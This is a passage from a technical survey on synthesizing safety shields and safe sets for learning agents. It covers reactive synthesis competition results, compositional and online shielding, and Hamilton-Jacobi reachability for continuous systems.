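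A further test used 200 larger random rules, whose automata had more than 20,000 states. With a limit of 30 minutes per rule, SemML solved 83, including all 30 that Strix solved, and neither tool solved the other 117. The gap probably overstates SemML's advantage, since these rules resemble its training data. A simple grid model of a robot has far more than 20,000 states, but the comparison is loose because the true automata may be much larger than that, and computing one state of an LTL automaton takes far more work than reading one entry of a table.

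Ranking moves wastes time in some games because the program must explore nearly all states anyway. One example is an arbiter, which grants several clients access to a shared resource.

Partial exploration also helps shield synthesis less than controller synthesis. A controller needs only one winning strategy, whereas a shield that permits every safe action needs the whole winning region, or at least the part the agent can reach. A strategy from a small explored part of the game still gives a valid shield, but it would overrule the agent whenever the agent tried to leave that part.

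### Design and results of SYNTCOMP

SYNTCOMP, the Reactive Synthesis Competition, has separate tracks for safety games given as circuits, for LTL rules and, since 2020, for parity games. In each track, tools either only decide whether a strategy exists or also produce one. From 2018 to 2021, each tool had one hour per problem, and a model checker (a program that verifies a finished system against a rule) confirmed the strategies. A single wrong answer disqualified a tool.

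The safety track is the closest to shield synthesis but has attracted the least work. Jacobs and colleagues report no new or updated tools in that track after 2018, and *Data, scripts, and results from SYNTCOMP 2024* (2024) covers only LTL, its finite-run version LTLf, and parity games. Recent progress is therefore visible mainly in the LTL track, whose specifications include requirements that no shield has to enforce.

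Strix led the LTL rankings from 2018 to 2021. It solved 93% of the problems in 2018, 94% in 2019, 98% in 2020 and 90% in 2021, when the set was larger and harder. The organisers generate bigger instances of a problem whenever more than one tool solves the existing ones too easily, so the percentages partly depend on how hard they make the set.

SemML won the 2024 contest for deciding whether a strategy exists. In its developers' own test on 1,111 problems from that year, it solved 1,000 and Strix 978. In 2025 the winner was ltlsynt, which builds the whole automaton but optimises it heavily. It solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems, two more than SemML. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, attribute the defeat to a crash that was trivial to fix. They reran the tools on 1,585 of the 2025 problems, with 30 minutes for each:

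| Tool | Existence of a strategy decided | Circuit produced or shown impossible |
|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

SemML 2.0 decided 89% of the problems, but all four tools solved 924 of them in under ten seconds, and none solved 128. Only about 530 problems could therefore distinguish the tools. A lead of a few dozen among those is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean that the tools can handle much larger systems.

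### Families that grow with a parameter

Many of the problems belong to families in which a parameter, such as the number of clients, sets the size. One family specifies a completion detector, which gives a signal once every client has reported and then starts again. The detector has to track which clients have reported, and n clients give 2ⁿ combinations, or about 134 million for the 27 clients in the largest competition instance.

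According to Křetínský and colleagues, raising a benchmark family's parameter by one often more than doubles the number of states. A family therefore tends to have many easy members, very few that are hard but solvable, and unlimited numbers that no tool can solve. If the work doubles with each step, a program a thousand times faster gets only ten steps further. In their 2025 comparison, SemML got one step further than Strix in many families with a solution, and two or more steps further in three families. Two of those three specify controllers for a bus that connects the parts of a chip.

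*Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 57 such families at the largest parameter values used in the competition. The best conventional tools solved 19 of them. Two large language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, solved an average of 38 and 41, respectively.

The language model reads the rule and writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. A model checker then either proves the circuit correct or returns a run that violates the rule, which the language model uses to repair the circuit. On the full set of 1,586 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt and 1,467, or 92%, after two repairs. With its reasoning switched off, it solved 123. Schmitt and colleagues compare the 1,467 with the competition winner's 1,297. SemML 2.0, which came out a month earlier, is a stronger baseline and reduces GPT-5.5's lead from 170 problems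 to about 90, although the two groups used different hardware and time limits.

The complexity theorems concern the hardest rules, so these results are consistent with them. Many of the competition's families have huge games with short, good solutions. The detector for 27 clients needs 27 bits of memory and a few lines of code, which a person or a language model can write without looking at 134 million states. The model checker still has to verify the result, but checking a candidate is usually easier than finding one, as with the guessed braking region for the car.

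The output circuit could serve as a fallback for a shield, though the study did not test this. The circuit chooses only one action in each situation, so it isn't a shield by itself, but a shield could permit any action after which the circuit can still take over safely. This would require identifying the states from which the circuit can do so, and the shield would forbid safe actions that this particular circuit can't recover from.

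### How far the benchmarks carry over

*Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, documents an October 2025 seminar for organisers of solver competitions. A panel there warned that benchmark sets often favour problems that existing tools already handle well, and that they may not reflect real tasks. SYNTCOMP's benchmarks are also unbalanced because many of the unsolvable problems are solvable ones with a contradiction added at some depth, so a tool that happens to be quick at finding this kind of contradiction gains many points at once.

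Hardware controllers, such as arbiters, multiplexers and bus protocols, make up much of the SYNTCOMP set. In 2021 the median problem had four yes-or-no inputs and three yes-or-no outputs. Learning agents usually work in quite different environments, where a single position with 100 values takes seven bits and the next position follows from arithmetic on several such variables. The logic of a drone's safety rule is often much simpler than a bus protocol, but the drone's model has far more states. Solving 89% of the SYNTCOMP problems is therefore weak evidence about whether solvers can handle shields for drones or cars.

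### Shields computed whole for learning agents

Most published shields for learning agents start from an explicit model, and the early models were small. The 602-state water tank game of Alshiekh and colleagues shows that the method works, but it shows little about how large a model the method can handle.

Probabilistic shields need a number for each state instead of a yes or no. A common way to compute it is value iteration. Let r_k(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s. It is always 1 for unsafe states, and r₀(s) is 0 for all others. For these other states, each round computes

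$$r_{k+1}(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r_k(s')$$

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state with risk 0.01 and with probability 0.1 to a state with risk 0.2, its own risk is 0.029.

Each round checks every possible successor of every action in every state, so the running time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps in the horizon. Tempest, an extension of the probabilistic model checker Storm, performs such computations and is the basis of the TempestPy library.

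Without a fixed horizon, the program needs a rule for when to stop, and small changes between rounds don't show that the values are close to correct. If a hovering drone crashes with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step and otherwise stays in the same state, it will eventually crash with probability 1. A program that stops once the values change by less than 10⁻⁶ would stop after the first round and report a risk of 10⁻⁷. More careful versions compute an upper bound as well as this lower bound and continue until the two meet, which can take many more rounds.

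Könighofer and colleagues' limit of billions of states for shields applies to a finite model of this kind, which the designer has already simplified for the safety rule. SYNTCOMP results can't confirm or refute this limit because they give the number of rules solved, not the number of states. To estimate the memory and time such a model would need, we assume five actions per state, four possible successors per action, 16 bytes to store each successor with its probability, a horizon of 100 steps, and a processing speed of a billion successors per second.

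| States | Risk of every action | Table of successors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 400 megabytes | 3.2 gigabytes | 20 seconds |
| 1 billion | 40 gigabytes | 320 gigabytes | 33 minutes |
| 10 billion | 400 gigabytes | 3.2 terabytes | 5.6 hours |

A computation that runs once before deployment can take a long time, so the main limit is memory. A billion states would already exceed the 252 gigabytes of the server on which Křetínský and colleagues tested SemML 2.0. Five variables with 100 values each give ten billion states, which is realistic only if the program avoids storing the successors of each state explicitly. It can recompute them from the equations of motion in every round, or compress them in a decision diagram if the model is regular enough.

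Exact shields need much less memory, since one bit per state is enough to record whether the state is lost. If the program recomputes the moves instead of storing them, ten billion states fit into 1.25 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. A sixth variable with 100 values raises this to 125 gigabytes, and a seventh to 12.5 terabytes.

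## Case studies of abstraction and decomposition in shield synthesis

Designers of shields for larger systems have to shrink the game before they solve it. They can leave out variables, merge neighbouring states, give each agent its own shield, or solve only the part of the game the agent is about to enter. Researchers have measured all of these, mostly in simulations of small systems.

### Leaving out variables

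In the cart-pole problem, a standard test for controllers, a motor pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The system's four variables are the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and speed. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) computes a shield that keeps the pole within 12 degrees of vertical, using only the pole's two variables. With 30 values per variable, this requires 900 states, compared with 810,000 for all four variables.

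Omitting the cart's position and speed does not make the shield more restrictive here, because the pole's motion depends only on its angle, its angular velocity and the force on the cart. If either also affected the pole, the shield would have to allow for all its possible values and would forbid more actions.

The cart should also stay within 2.4 metres of its starting point. Brorholt and colleagues left this to the training objective, which penalises the cart whenever it strays too far. If hitting the end of the track were dangerous, the shield would need all four variables again.

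### Merging states into cells

Angles and speeds are continuous, so a program cannot list all their values. The usual remedy is to divide the range of each variable into intervals, which cuts the state space into rectangular cells. The program then treats each cell as one state of a finite game. An action leads from a cell to every cell that can be reached from at least one point in it. A shield that is safe for the cells is safe for every point in them, but the program may fail to find a shield even when one exists.

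Suppose a robot moves 3 metres per step along a corridor divided into 10-metre cells. A robot near the end of a cell can reach the next cell in one step. The game does not record where in the new cell the robot is, so the program must assume the robot could cross the next border one step later. In the game, the robot can therefore cover 10 metres per step, more than three times its real speed, so the shield stops it much too early. Smaller cells reduce the error, but halving their width in each of d dimensions multiplies their number by 2^d.

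Cells also work badly when the system moves at an angle to their edges. In one example from Brorholt and colleagues, an object circles a round obstacle and never touches it. With a grid of 4 × 4 square cells, the program marks every cell as unsafe, because each contains some point whose path leads into a cell already marked unsafe. In polar coordinates (angle and distance from the centre), the object's distance never changes, so no safe cell leads to an unsafe one and a coarse grid is enough.

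The researchers applied the same idea to three control problems:

| System | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The satellite can also move inwards and outwards, and polar coordinates suit it for the same reason as before. In the bouncing-ball problem, the ball loses energy at each bounce, and the agent has to keep it bouncing by hitting it when it is at least 4 metres up. The ball's height p and velocity v change all the time, but its energy per unit of mass, gp + v²/2, stays constant between bounces and hits. Using energy and velocity as coordinates shrank the grid by a factor of 800. When energy was paired with height instead, every cell was classified as unsafe, because energy and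 height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

For the cart-pole, the researchers knew of no useful constant. They ran three rounds of the backward computation on a 20 × 20 grid, which was too coarse to give a shield in the original coordinates. They then fitted a curve midway between the resulting upper and lower decision boundaries, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. In the new coordinates, a 20 × 20 grid was fine enough.

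A poor grid can also make the agent perform worse. The satellite agent earned an average reward of 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the shield from the original grid, and 1.50 with the shield from the transformed grid.

The savings are approximate because the researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields being compared looked similar. Their program finds a cell's successors by simulating sample points. For the ball, this took 19 minutes in the original coordinates, compared with 41 hours for an analysis that covers every point. Sampling can miss a successor, so the guarantee is weaker than a proof. All three shields cover only two variables. A good transformation reduces the number of intervals per variable, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

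### One shield per car

Systems with many agents have many variables, but each agent often interacts with only a few others. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses this limited interaction to compute shields for a platoon, a line of cars that follow one another closely. The environment drives the front car, and a separate agent drives each of the others. Once per second, each agent chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. Every gap between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

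The researchers tried to compute one central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the computation done. When they lowered the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute. Separate shields for the same task took 3 seconds.

Each separate shield needs only three variables: the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the gap between them. The obvious local rule is to keep the gap ahead between 0 and 200 metres. A shield for this rule exists for the last car in the line but not for any other controlled car. In the model, two cars that touch are damaged and stop. A car in the middle cannot prevent the car behind from ramming it, and once damaged it cannot get out of the way if the car ahead reverses. The program must allow for this from every state, so it finds no safe state. Letting the car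 observe the gap behind it would not help, since it still could not stop the car behind from ramming it.

The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will never hit it. This is safe because the shield of the car behind enforces exactly that. The technique is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and here it works from the back of the line to the front:

1. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. The shield guarantees that the car never hits the one ahead.
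2. The program removes from the next car's model all moves in which the last car would break this guarantee, and computes a shield for what remains.
3. It repeats this for each car further up the line.

The order of dependence matters because if two agents each kept a guarantee only on condition that the other kept its own, both could violate their guarantees at the same moment without either being first. In the platoon, each car relies only on cars behind it, which rules out this circular dependence. The guarantee does require every controlled car to run its shield, since a human driver in the middle of the line would invalidate the assumption of the car ahead.

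All the controlled cars have the same local problem, so the program needs to solve it only once. Solving it for the full 200-metre range took 6.5 seconds, and the resulting shield was used for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

If speeds come in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, as the accelerations suggest, the local problem has about 51,000 states. The central problem for three cars has about 10 million with the 50-metre limit and 160 million with the 200-metre limit. A fast program could probably solve both, so the 78 minutes may partly reflect slow software. For ten cars, however, the central problem has more than 10³² states, too many for any program that has to visit them all.

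Brorholt and colleagues also compared their shielded agents with agents trained by MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent learning method, with a penalty for each step in an unsafe state. They doubled the penalty from 100 until safety started to get worse, and settled on 1,600. Agents were scored on the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, where lower was better. The best total was 26,435 for the shielded agents, or about 29 metres per gap, and 16,854 for the penalised agents, or about 19 metres. The penalised agents got this close by accepting a risk of crashing, and many of their test runs were still unsafe at the end of training. Their totals also varied widely and were often above 100,000. The shielded agents used a different learning algorithm and trained one after another, so the shield does not explain the whole difference.

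### The chemical plant

The same study includes a chemical plant with ten connected production units, each with a storage tank. Every half second, an agent at each unit opens or closes three inflows, but it cannot stop material from flowing out to other units. No tank may reach 50 litres, and the two units that supply the plant's customers must not run empty.

This rule also fails when each agent has to enforce its share alone. One of the two supplying units may face twice the demand that its single external source can cover, so it depends on deliveries from other units. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to keep its tank from running empty, although the original rule applies this requirement to only two. The first three units can do so without help, the next two rely on those three, and so on down to the customers. The units differ only in whether they have one or two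 outflows, so two shields were enough for the whole plant, and computing them took less than a second.

The researchers in both studies worked out the local promises by hand. They call this "an art" and leave automating it to future work. The computing times do not include this effort, which required knowing that cars crash from behind and that tanks depend on the tanks upstream.

### Rules that involve many agents

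A local shield takes little computation only if few variables matter to each agent. If a car in the platoon also had to account for the car two places ahead, its local problem would have five variables instead of three. By the count above, the problem would grow from 51,000 to 160 million states, as large as the central problem for three cars.

A rule can also link all the agents at once. Suppose the gaps in the ten-car platoon must never total more than 500 metres. A designer could limit each of the nine gaps to 55 metres, and the local shields would enforce the rule. But they would also stop one gap from growing to 60 metres when all the others were at 20, which the rule allows. The more the agents need to trade such margins, the more safe behaviour a fixed division of the limit rules out.

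Factored shields divide the map rather than the team of agents. Each shield covers one region, and agents join or leave it at the region's border. Brorholt and colleagues note that this greatly reduces computation only if few agents ever interact. Dynamic shields extend the idea by merging the shields of agents that come close to one another, but these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead and require the agents to communicate.

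In 2022, Daniel Melcer and colleagues split a finished central shield into local ones. In each situation, their method starts with one safe joint action and adds actions to each agent's list as long as every combination stays safe. The agents then don't need to communicate. But the method requires computing the central shield first, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for synthesis.

Separate lists also exclude some safe behaviour. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is both choosing 1. Three of the four combinations are safe, but separate lists can permit at most two of them. If the first agent may choose freely, the second must always choose 0, even when choosing 1 would be best for the team.

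Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents choose between such arrangements and rely on one another in a circle. In one of their test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through. The runner must always have a way back. No independent shield can ensure this once the runner has passed a door, because the others might step off their plates. A contract solves this by committing the other two agents to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

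To check a contract, the program combines the model with one automaton for each agent's promise. It starts with the set W₀ of all combined states and repeatedly computes

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, x : \text{no promise is broken in } x \text{ and some lists } R_1,\dots,R_n \text{ keep the system in } W_k \,\}$$

where each list contains at least one action for its agent, and every combination of listed actions must lead into W_k. The contract is valid if the initial state is never removed and the promises together imply the safety rule. The circle does no harm, because the program checks all promises together: if they have all held so far, every permitted combination of actions keeps them for another step.

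This does not reduce the size of the game. A list may contain a single action, so a state survives whenever at least one joint action is safe. The program therefore solves a full central game, on a model at least as large as the original, for each contract whose promises imply the safety rule. Adalat and colleagues tested small cases, including a platoon of three cars with speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20. For the platoon, the search considered 12,001 contracts and found 22 valid ones. The reported training times exclude the search time.

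Contracts do provide coordination. In three of the six test environments, including the one with the doors, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more than agents with independent shields and nearly as much as agents under central control.

### Dividing a map when sensors hide the state

When sensors measure only part of the state, the game used to synthesize the shield can grow exponentially with the number of states, so dividing the model into parts can help more than it would under full observation.

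In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divided grid worlds into quadrants and computed a shield for each. Each part consists of a quadrant and the states just across its border, so that its shield can check where a step out of the quadrant leads. During operation, each shield tracks the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields permit. The table compares this method with a single shield on the largest case in each task that the single shield could handle and on the next larger one. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

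| Task and grid size | States in full model | Time for one shield | States per part | Time for all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | over the limit | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | over the limit | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 10 | 16,391 | over the limit | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
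| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | over the limit | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Hidden information can affect synthesis time more than the number of states does. In the obstacle task, the agent does not know where it starts or exactly how far each move takes it, and it can observe only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. A single shield for this task took over an hour and a half to synthesize with 257 states, whereas one for the evasion task took 25 minutes with more than 10,000.

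Carr and colleagues state that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods. The reported gains on individual tasks are smaller. In the interception task, the largest model they solved in parts was about five times as large as the largest they solved whole. The ratio was about four in the refuelling task and about 1.6 in the obstacle task. In the evasion task, they solved a 16 × 16 grid in parts but give no state count for the full model, because even building it exceeded the limit.

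Their safety proof shows that a permitted action never leads directly into an unsafe state, but it does not show that the agent always has a permitted action. Suppose a fast vehicle crosses into the next quadrant just in front of a wall. The first quadrant's shield allows the crossing because the border state is safe, but every action in the second quadrant then leads to a crash. In the experiments, the agents with divided shields had no safety violations, but the researchers had chosen the divisions by hand to suit each task. They suggest that a program could look for weakly connected regions of the model instead.

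### Computing a shield during operation

An agent usually visits only a small part of its state space, so a shield computed in advance covers many states the agent never reaches. Online shielding instead analyses each decision shortly before the agent has to make it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) tests this method on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake can change direction only at crossings. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the program works out where both snakes could be when it reaches the next crossing. For each direction the agent could take there, the program computes the lowest achievable risk of a collision within a fixed number of further steps. If the opponent makes a choice in the meantime, the program can update the result.

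On a laptop processor, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than one second in each of 200 measured computations. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst. With close to 30 steps, the average was above 10 seconds and the worst case was on the order of minutes. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps but hardly depended on the length of the snakes, although longer snakes have exponentially more possible positions.

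The researchers compare this with a 2020 study in which Nils Jansen, Könighofer and others computed a shield in advance for a similar game. That shield looked 10 steps ahead and took about six hours to compute. The comparison is loose because the games and programs differed. Online shielding also postpones much of the computation rather than avoiding it. At one second per decision, 21,600 decisions take six hours, and training an agent can require far more decisions than that. Online shielding has clearer advantages in that it needs no large table and can handle maps that were unknown before deployment.

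With a lookahead of 15 steps, the learning snake never lost through a collision during training. Afterwards it won 96 of 100 games with its shield, while a snake trained without a shield won 54. In another experiment, snakes trained with a shield did worse than unshielded ones once the researchers removed it. The shield's computation therefore has to continue for as long as the agent operates.

Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on the computing time, so an agent may reach a crossing before the shield computation finishes. They therefore recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait. A warehouse robot can wait by stopping in a corridor, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. The method also needs time between decisions. If the agent must choose at every step, there is almost no time to compute, and the number of possible futures grows much faster.

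A shield with limited lookahead also cannot guarantee that the agent can stay safe forever. In the earlier example of a car in front of a wall, the car at speed 5 needs at least 14 free cells to be sure of stopping, because the icy road may push it one cell further in every step. A shield that looks one step ahead detects the danger only when 4 or fewer cells are free, so it would allow speed 5 with 10 free cells, where a crash may already be unavoidable. Looking four steps ahead is enough at this speed, because the set of lost states stops growing after the fourth round. However, a designer who has not solved the full game does not know how many steps are enough. Könighofer and colleagues advise looking further ahead than the longest stretch between two neighbouring decision points, which prevents many accidents but does not rule them out.

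### Running a shield only in risky regions

Some shields are slow to run even after preparation. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used shields for continuous inputs that check a large set of logical formulas at every step instead of looking up an answer. In Particle World, a simulated navigation task, the agent ran 31 to 40 times slower with the shield than without it, although the shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions.

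Corsi and colleagues therefore looked for situations in which the trained network never needs correcting. Their program repeatedly divides the space of possible inputs and tests samples until each region either seems safe or contains an unsafe case. The verification tool Marabou then tries to prove that the network acts safely on every input in the regions that seem safe. If it fails for a region, the program counts that region as risky. This process left about 60,000 risky regions on average, so the program merges neighbouring ones to make them quicker to look up. Merging may add some safe inputs to a risky region, which adds computing time but does not make the shield less safe. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in a risky region.

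| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29 to 45% | 1 to 62% |
| Slowdown with the selective shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The ranges cover five trained agents for each task. In Mapless Navigation, where a robot finds its way with local sensors, the shield almost never ran for three agents but ran more than half the time for the other two. How much the method saves therefore depends heavily on how safely each agent has learned to behave.

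For Particle World, verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent on a 160-processor cluster. The proof applies to one trained network, so further training would require a new proof. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verification to save time and relied on the samples, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. That matters because testing had already proved misleading in Particle World, where the five agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but verification found inputs on which each would act unsafely.

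Even with the selective shield, the agents in Particle World were at least 13 times slower than without a shield. The researchers measured this on an ordinary laptop and report only the ratios. With a control period of 10 milliseconds, a slowdown of 13 times is harmless if the network alone takes 0.1 milliseconds, but too much if it takes one millisecond.

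## Computing safe sets for continuous systems on grids and with neural networks

The grids in the previous section recorded only which cell a system was in, which made a slow robot look more than three times as fast as it was. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, stores at every grid point the smallest distance from failure that the system will have if it starts there, rather than only whether it is safe. This distance usually changes smoothly from point to point, so a program can estimate where between two points the safe set ends. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid it, most recently by training neural networks to approximate the distances.

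### The value function and its equation

The designer starts with a margin function ℓ(x), which is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failed ones. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical choice. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest margin between time t and the end of a horizon T if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible:

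$$V(x,t) = \inf_{w}\ \sup_{u}\ \min_{s \in [t,T]} \ell(x(s))$$

Here u is the controller's input over time and w is the disturbance, such as wind or a hostile aircraft. The disturbance can depend on the controller's current input but not on later ones. States with V > 0 are safe for the whole horizon. The others form the backward reachable tube, which is much like the set of lost states in a safety game because the disturbance can force a failure from them within the horizon.

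The value function satisfies the equation

$$\min\{\,\partial_t V + H,\ \ \ell - V\,\} = 0, \qquad H = \max_u \min_w\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w)$$

with V(x, T) = ℓ(x) at the end of the horizon. The function f gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V contains the slopes of V in each variable. H, the Hamiltonian, is therefore the fastest rise in V that the controller can secure by moving the system. At every state, one of the two terms in the braces is zero and the other is not negative. If ℓ − V is zero, the smallest margin is the present one. If it is positive, a worse moment lies ahead, and V stays constant as long as both sides make their best moves. Mathematicians call an equation of this form a variational inequality.

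### A braking car

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and drives towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes can decelerate it at 6 m/s², but a slope may reduce this by 1 m/s². The margin is the distance d.

The computation starts at the end of the horizon, where V equals d, and works backwards in small time steps. At the grid point for 30 metres and 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, V starts at 30 metres. In the first step, V does not yet depend on speed, so braking brings no benefit and V falls by 2 metres to 28. After that step, V is 0.1 metres lower for each additional metre per second, a slope of −0.1 in speed. In the second step, H is therefore −20 + 0.1 × 5 = −19.5, and V falls to 26.05. The exact value is 26.1, and smaller steps would come closer to it.

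At 20 m/s the car needs 17.5 metres to stay safe for one second, 30 metres for two, 37.5 for three and 40 for four. Horizons longer than four seconds don't increase the distance, because the car has stopped by then. The value function converges to V = d − v²/10, and a grid of 101 × 101 points is enough to store it.

A safety filter based on V looks up the value of V at the current state and lets the agent's action through while that value is above a small threshold. At the threshold, the filter applies the input that maximises H, which here is full braking. With a threshold of 2 metres, it would intervene at 42 metres for a car driving at 20 m/s. A smoother filter limits how fast V may fall, which amounts to using V as a barrier function.

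### How many variables a grid can hold

Current solvers run on graphics processors (GPUs), which update many grid points at once. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) timed a new solver against hj_reachability, a widely used library from Stanford. The three-variable problem in this comparison is a standard benchmark in which one vehicle tries to hit another, and the variables are their relative position and heading.

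| Variables | Points per variable | New solver, desktop GPU | New solver, embedded GPU | hj_reachability, desktop GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 6.8 ms | 18.6 ms | 86 ms |
| 3 | 51 | 8.9 ms | 28.9 ms | 52 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 102 ms | 355 ms | 804 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 16 ms | 54 ms | 150 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 222 ms | not reported | 3,885 ms |

Each time is for a complete solution. A robot could therefore recompute its safe set while it moves, such as when the wind changes. Earlier applications typically spent minutes to hours computing one solution before deployment. Weekly and Bayen leave testing such a filter under conditions that change during a mission to future work. They limit real-time use to at most four variables, and with four only on a coarse grid.

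A solution computed once in advance can take longer. Scaling the slowest four-variable time of the new solver by the number of points gives rough estimates for larger problems with 51 points per variable:

| Variables | Points | Memory for one copy | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 345 million | 1.4 gigabytes | 11 seconds |
| 6 | 17.6 billion | 70 gigabytes | 10 minutes |
| 7 | 897 billion | 3.6 terabytes | 8 hours |
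| 12 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 billion terabytes | 300,000 years |

The true figures would be higher, because every extra variable adds work at each point and a solver keeps more than one copy of the grid. The desktop GPU in these tests has 20 gigabytes of memory, enough for five variables but not six. Other researchers report similar limits. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) puts the limit for grid solutions at five or six variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts it at five, and mentions an attempt at seven on a very coarse grid that quickly accumulated numerical errors.

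With ten points per variable, the table for a full twelve-variable quadrotor model would fit in 4 terabytes, but the headings on the grid would be 36 degrees apart.

Grid solutions also contain errors. On the four-variable problem, the unsafe set from Weekly and Bayen's solver was about 7% smaller than the one from hj_reachability. The two programs treated the edges of the grid differently and applied different amounts of numerical smoothing. With both settings aligned, the results agreed to within 0.6%. A designer who needs a cautious answer should therefore not rely on the exact position of the computed boundary.

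### Systems that need no full grid

Some systems split into parts that do not affect one another. Suppose a drone can accelerate independently along three axes and has to stay within the walls of a room. Each axis has one position and one velocity, so three small grids with 7,803 points in total replace a six-variable grid with 17.6 billion. The drone is safe exactly when it is safe along every axis, and its value is the smallest of the three. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) shows that, for n variables with k grid points each, the work falls from the order of kⁿ to kᵐ, where m is the number of variables in the largest part. To save memory as well, the program must avoid building the full combined table. It can instead combine the parts only within a small region of interest.

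The safety rule has to split into the same groups of variables as the motion. An obstacle in the middle of the room would link the axes, since the drone hits it only if all three coordinates lie within its bounds at once. A real quadrotor's motion does not split exactly, because it moves sideways by tilting. Near hover, engineers often use a simplified model in which forward motion depends only on pitch and sideways motion only on roll. The twelve variables then fall into two groups of four and two groups of two, all small enough for a current GPU. The resulting safe set is exact for that model, but the model ignores the lift that a quadrotor loses when it tilts steeply.

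When the parts affect one another, a designer can treat a variable from another part as a disturbance that may take any value in its range. This gives a cautious approximation. In *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016), computing time grew about linearly with the number of sections these ranges were divided into.

Hopf formulas avoid the grid altogether by computing the value at a single state. *A Primal-Dual Method for Optimal Control and Trajectory Generation in High-Dimensional Systems* (2017) uses the form

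$$\varphi(x,t) = \max_{p}\ \{\, \langle x,p\rangle - J^*(p) - t\,H(p) \,\}$$

where t is the remaining time, J is the function that gives the value when no time remains, and J*(p) is the largest value of ⟨p, x⟩ − J(x) over all states x. As a small example, let J(x) = x²/2 and let the system move towards zero at a speed of up to 1, so that H(p) = |p|. For x greater than t, the maximum lies at p = x − t and gives φ = (x − t)²/2, which is J at the nearest point to zero that the system can reach in time. The best p is also the slope of φ, which a filter needs to choose its action.

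For twelve variables, this is an optimisation over twelve numbers instead of a table with 10²⁰ entries. However, J must be convex, so it cannot represent two separate obstacles, and H must not depend on the state. Linear systems meet the second condition after a change of variables, but most vehicles are nonlinear. *Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (2017) left nonlinear systems to future work. Since then, researchers have treated the error of a linear approximation as an additional disturbance, which gives a cautious result. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) instead uses the Koopman operator, which describes nonlinear motion as linear motion in a different set of variables.

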